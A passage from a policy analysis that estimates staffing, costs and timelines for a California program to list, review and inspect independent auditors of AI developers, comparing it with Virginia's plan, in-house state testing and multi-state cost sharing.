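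In the third version, GovOps also inspects finished audits. It examines all eight audits of frontier developers and one in twenty of the others. For the audit of Larkfield, the invented developer, state staff spend eight weeks checking the auditor's working papers, and specialists spend another eight on the technical evidence. Inspecting an ordinary audit takes four weeks of staff time. This version would probably need a new law, because AB 1405 doesn't provide for routine inspections.

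The table shows the person-weeks of state staff time each year.

| Task | List only | Document review | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating criteria and rules | 10 | 46 | 60 |
| Running working groups | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Operating the register | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Reviewing entries and applications | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Checking conflicts of interest | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Inspecting audits | 0 | 0 | 164 |
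| Investigating complaints | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Hearing appeals | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Protecting confidential files | 6 | 20 | 46 |
| Coordinating with other states | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Managing the program | 46 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 138 | 322 | 552 |
| Full-time posts | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Appeals take longer in the third version because some auditors will dispute inspectors' findings. Confidential files also need more protection. A list contains little worth stealing, but Pellworth's application might include secret test questions, and an inspector's copy of an audit could describe weaknesses in Larkfield's security. The files also accumulate, because GovOps must keep misconduct reports for at least ten years.

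A list of 100 auditors may need a staff of three, because a smaller team could be slow to process requests. The Department of Technology has a two-person team that manages more than 900 local government web domains and receives over 100 new requests a year, and each request takes about eight weeks. According to the California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5, the department wants $147,000 a year for consultants and expects them to cut the wait to two weeks. A similar delay at GovOps would matter more, because an auditor can't sell covered audits until it has registered.

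| Yearly cost | List only | Document review | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State staff | $639,000 | $1,491,000 | $2,556,000 |
| Outside specialists | $0 | $154,000 | $647,000 |
| Systems and security | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Payments to working-group members | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $839,000 | $2,005,000 | $3,763,000 |

The amounts for systems are guesses. The estimate includes $60,000 to pay members of working groups, although SB 813 doesn't provide for that pay. It leaves out the California Board of Accountancy's work on complaints about accountants. Building the platform would add a one-time cost of perhaps $1 million.

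Even the inspection version costs less than $5 million, the low end of GovOps's range, although the program GovOps priced involved no inspections. Perhaps GovOps expected many more auditors or an expensive platform. The workloads assumed here could also be too low. If every task took state staff and specialists twice as long, the inspection version would cost about $7 million.

### Which costs grow

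Some of this work takes about the same time no matter how many auditors the state has. The criteria only need to be written once, and adding names to a website costs little. Other costs rise with the number of auditors or the number of audits that GovOps inspects.

| Cost depends on | List only | Document review | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (fixed) | $720,000 | $1.24 million | $1.69 million |
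| Number of auditors | $120,000 | $770,000 | $820,000 |
| Number of audits inspected | $0 | $0 | $1.25 million |

The cost per auditor of a list would therefore fall as the list grows, from about $8,400 with 100 auditors to about $3,000 with 400. The state can't count on similar savings from IVOs, because each new application needs its own expert review.

Inspections could increase the total the most. The next table varies only the share of ordinary audits that GovOps inspects and still includes all eight frontier audits.

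| Share of ordinary audits inspected | Number inspected | Posts needed | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 12 | $3.8 million |
| 20% | 100 | 19 | $5.2 million |
| 100% | 500 | 53 | $12.6 million |

On these assumptions, inspecting a frontier audit costs about $99,000, five times as much as inspecting an ordinary one. Inspecting all eight frontier audits costs about $790,000. If the state cared mainly about catastrophic risk, it could skip the routine inspections of ordinary audits and reduce the total to $3.3 million. That would be a reasonable place to start, though it would leave people who rely on audits of hiring software with only the complaints system.

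### Virginia's smaller estimate

Virginia's HB 797 would have created a similar program, with the state's IT agency licensing IVOs on the advice of a 12-member board. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) estimated that the program would cost $1 million to start and $860,000 to run in its first year, rising to about $1.4 million a year by 2031.

The $860,000 had three parts:

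- $300,000 for two staff and related technical support
- $60,000 for the board, at $5,000 per member
- $500,000 for 20 AI projects, at about $25,000 each.

The whole increase by 2031 comes from the projects, whose number the agency expected to grow by 20% a year. They seem to be uses of AI within Virginia's state government, so their cost is of little use in estimating the cost of supervising auditors. Without them, the licensing program would have cost $360,000 a year, less than a fifth of the cost of the document-review version for California.

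Virginia's plan seems to budget too little for careful licensing. The board and the two employees were supposed to monitor the licensing of IVOs and audit the IVOs, but $5,000 buys only about three days of a specialist's time. Board members might have volunteered more time, or their employers might have lent them, which would have raised questions about independence.

The estimate was more realistic about fees. The $1 million was seed money because licensing revenue would arrive a year late, after the agency had written its rules, built its system and admitted the first IVOs. California also faces a delay between its startup costs and its first fee revenue.

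Virginia decided to study the idea first. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 for a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for these organizations is feasible. That would pay for about three weeks of a specialist's time, so the commission will probably have to rely on other people's research.

### Testing models in-house

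A state could employ its own evaluators instead of supervising private ones. The AAL-2 audit of Larkfield included 60 person-weeks for testing the model, trying to bypass its safeguards, repeating the developer's tests and looking for hidden abilities. Doing this work annually for eight developers would take 480 person-weeks, or just over ten full-time testers. At $400,000 each, they would cost about $4.2 million a year, and computing at $300,000 per developer would add $2.4 million.

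The $6.6 million total is almost twice the cost of the inspection version, and it excludes managers and secure offices. It would cover only one round of tests a year. If each developer released three important models in a year and the state tested all of them, the state would need about 31 testers and $19.7 million.

National governments already spend sums of this size. CAISI, the US federal testing office, has $15 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million, or $86 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. Much of the British budget pays for research, so it overstates what a state would need for routine tests. The EU AI Office's budget is a poor guide to the cost of testing because the office also enforces the AI Act.

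Developers couldn't choose a state laboratory or cut off its income, and its staff could inspect private audits when they weren't testing models. But neither California law gives GovOps a right to test a developer's models. Ten testers would also be a large share of a field of only a few hundred people, and many of them would repeat work that CAISI or the developers' own evaluators had already done. Coordination seems a better use of a small state budget, if the state has enough expertise to recognize bad work.

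### Hiring people who can judge an evaluation

That expertise will be hard to hire at $213,000 a post, which covers more than salary and is about half the $400,000 assumed for a specialist in testing frontier models. A state can probably hire good administrators, investigators and accountants at its normal rates. It is much less likely to attract people a developer would pay several times as much, unless they want the job for other reasons.

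Even ordinary staff may cost more than the Controller expected. If each of the twelve people in the inspection version cost $281,000, as at the Office of Civil Rights, the program would need another $816,000 a year, bringing the total to about $4.6 million.

Hiring contractors is the obvious way to avoid the pay limits. California has already taken a similar approach to SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, for which the Department of Technology asked for one permanent IT manager and $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants in the first year. The inspection version needs 84 weeks of specialist time, a little less than two full-time jobs. GovOps could hire two permanent specialists for $800,000, but two people are unlikely to know enough about biology, cyberattacks, model deception and data center security. It could instead contract a different expert for each file for $647,000.

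Specialists who work for GovOps one month may want to work for Larkfield the next. GovOps would have to check their conflicts of interest as carefully as it checks the auditors', and some of the best candidates will already work for an IVO. University researchers are one alternative, though many receive research grants or free computing from developers.

Contracting with these specialists also costs money. The California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 reports that a standard technology purchase takes 0.625 of a staff position, while the state's more open-ended method for AI projects takes 3.25 positions. If those figures mean a full year's work, a standard purchase uses about $133,000 of staff time and the open-ended method about $692,000. That is too much to spend on a separate contract for each biologist, so GovOps should sign one multi-year contract with a pool of specialists and call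 on them as needed.

At least one or two permanent employees should understand model testing well enough to choose the specialist contractors and question their conclusions. Otherwise the agency would have to rely on the contractors to judge their own work.

### Sharing the work between states

Eight frontier developers don't need a separate set of inspectors in every state. If California, Illinois and New York each ran the inspection version alone, together they would spend $11.3 million a year, paying three times for much of the same work.

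| Work the states could share | Yearly cost for one state |
|---|---|
| Writing criteria and running working groups | $430,000 |
| Reviewing IVOs and their conflicts of interest | $478,000 |
| Inspecting eight frontier audits | $789,000 |
| Total | $1.7 million |

The three states would spend $5.1 million a year doing this work separately. Doing it once, with each state hiring a coordinator for $213,000, would cost $2.3 million and save them about $2.8 million. A joint team would also need fewer of the rare specialists than three separate teams, which may matter more than the money.

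Differences between the states' laws make sharing difficult. Illinois officials have no explicit right to an unredacted audit report, so they might have nothing useful to give a joint inspector. Each state also has its own rules on public records, and a developer would reasonably want to know which ones protected its files. Full sharing would therefore need legislation or a formal agreement between states.

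States could more easily recognize one another's decisions. SB 813 doesn't mention other states' agencies, but it lets GovOps consult any stakeholder it considers relevant. Illinois could publish California's list of IVOs at almost no cost, for developers looking for an auditor. But if California's criteria were weak, every state that relied on them would have the same problem.

### The deadlines of 2028 and 2029

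GovOps must finish the IVO criteria by January 1, 2028 and open the auditor register by January 1, 2029. Its main problem is when the money might arrive. According to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), state leaders announced their budget agreement on June 26, 2026. Governor Newsom signed the audit laws more than two months later.

An amendment to that budget became law on September 18, nine days after the audit laws. The summary in CalMatters' *AB 113* (2026) mentions only general spending changes, so it doesn't show whether GovOps received funding for this work. No budget request from GovOps for either program has turned up.

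The legislature can set money aside before a law passes. The 2025–26 budget provided $1.5 million a year for another new GovOps office, a council on career education, on condition that the necessary bills passed. GovOps then asked for permission to create four posts in the next budget. The request for SB 53 followed the more usual timetable, in which a law passes one year and the agency asks for staff the next. On that timetable, legislators would consider GovOps's request in the spring of 2027 and the money would arrive in July.

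The schedule below assumes the document-review version and new money in July 2027.

| Period | Main work | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | Start the working groups, draft the IVO criteria and argue for a budget | 2, borrowed from other work |
| July–December 2027 | Hire staff, take public comments, publish the criteria and choose a contractor for the register | 5 |
| January–June 2028 | Review the first IVO applications and build the register | 5 |
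| July–December 2028 | Set the registration fees, test the register and train staff to handle complaints | 7 |
| From January 2029 | Open the register, investigate complaints and read the IVOs' yearly reports | 7 |

The schedule is tightest in the second half of 2027. If the criteria count as regulations, the public must have at least 45 days to comment, and GovOps must then answer the comments and send the rules to another state office for legal review. GovOps would need to publish a draft by about early September, two months after the money arrived, so the working groups have to do most of their work before then, with borrowed staff.

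GovOps should start looking for a contractor before 2028, even though the register has an extra year. When the Department of Technology tried to hire an operator for a state broadband network in May 2024, it got too few qualified bidders and had to start again in October 2025. A website is much simpler, but a similar 17-month delay would still use up nearly all the time between July 2027 and the register's opening.

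On this schedule, GovOps would spend about $3.2 million before the first auditor paid a fee, including $2 million for staff, $1 million for the platform and $154,000 for specialists to review the first ten IVO applications. If the legislature provided no money in 2027, the next regular budget would not begin until July 2028, six months after the criteria were due. GovOps could then publish the criteria late, since SB 813 has no penalty for missing the deadline, or settle for criteria simple enough for two borrowed employees to apply without help.
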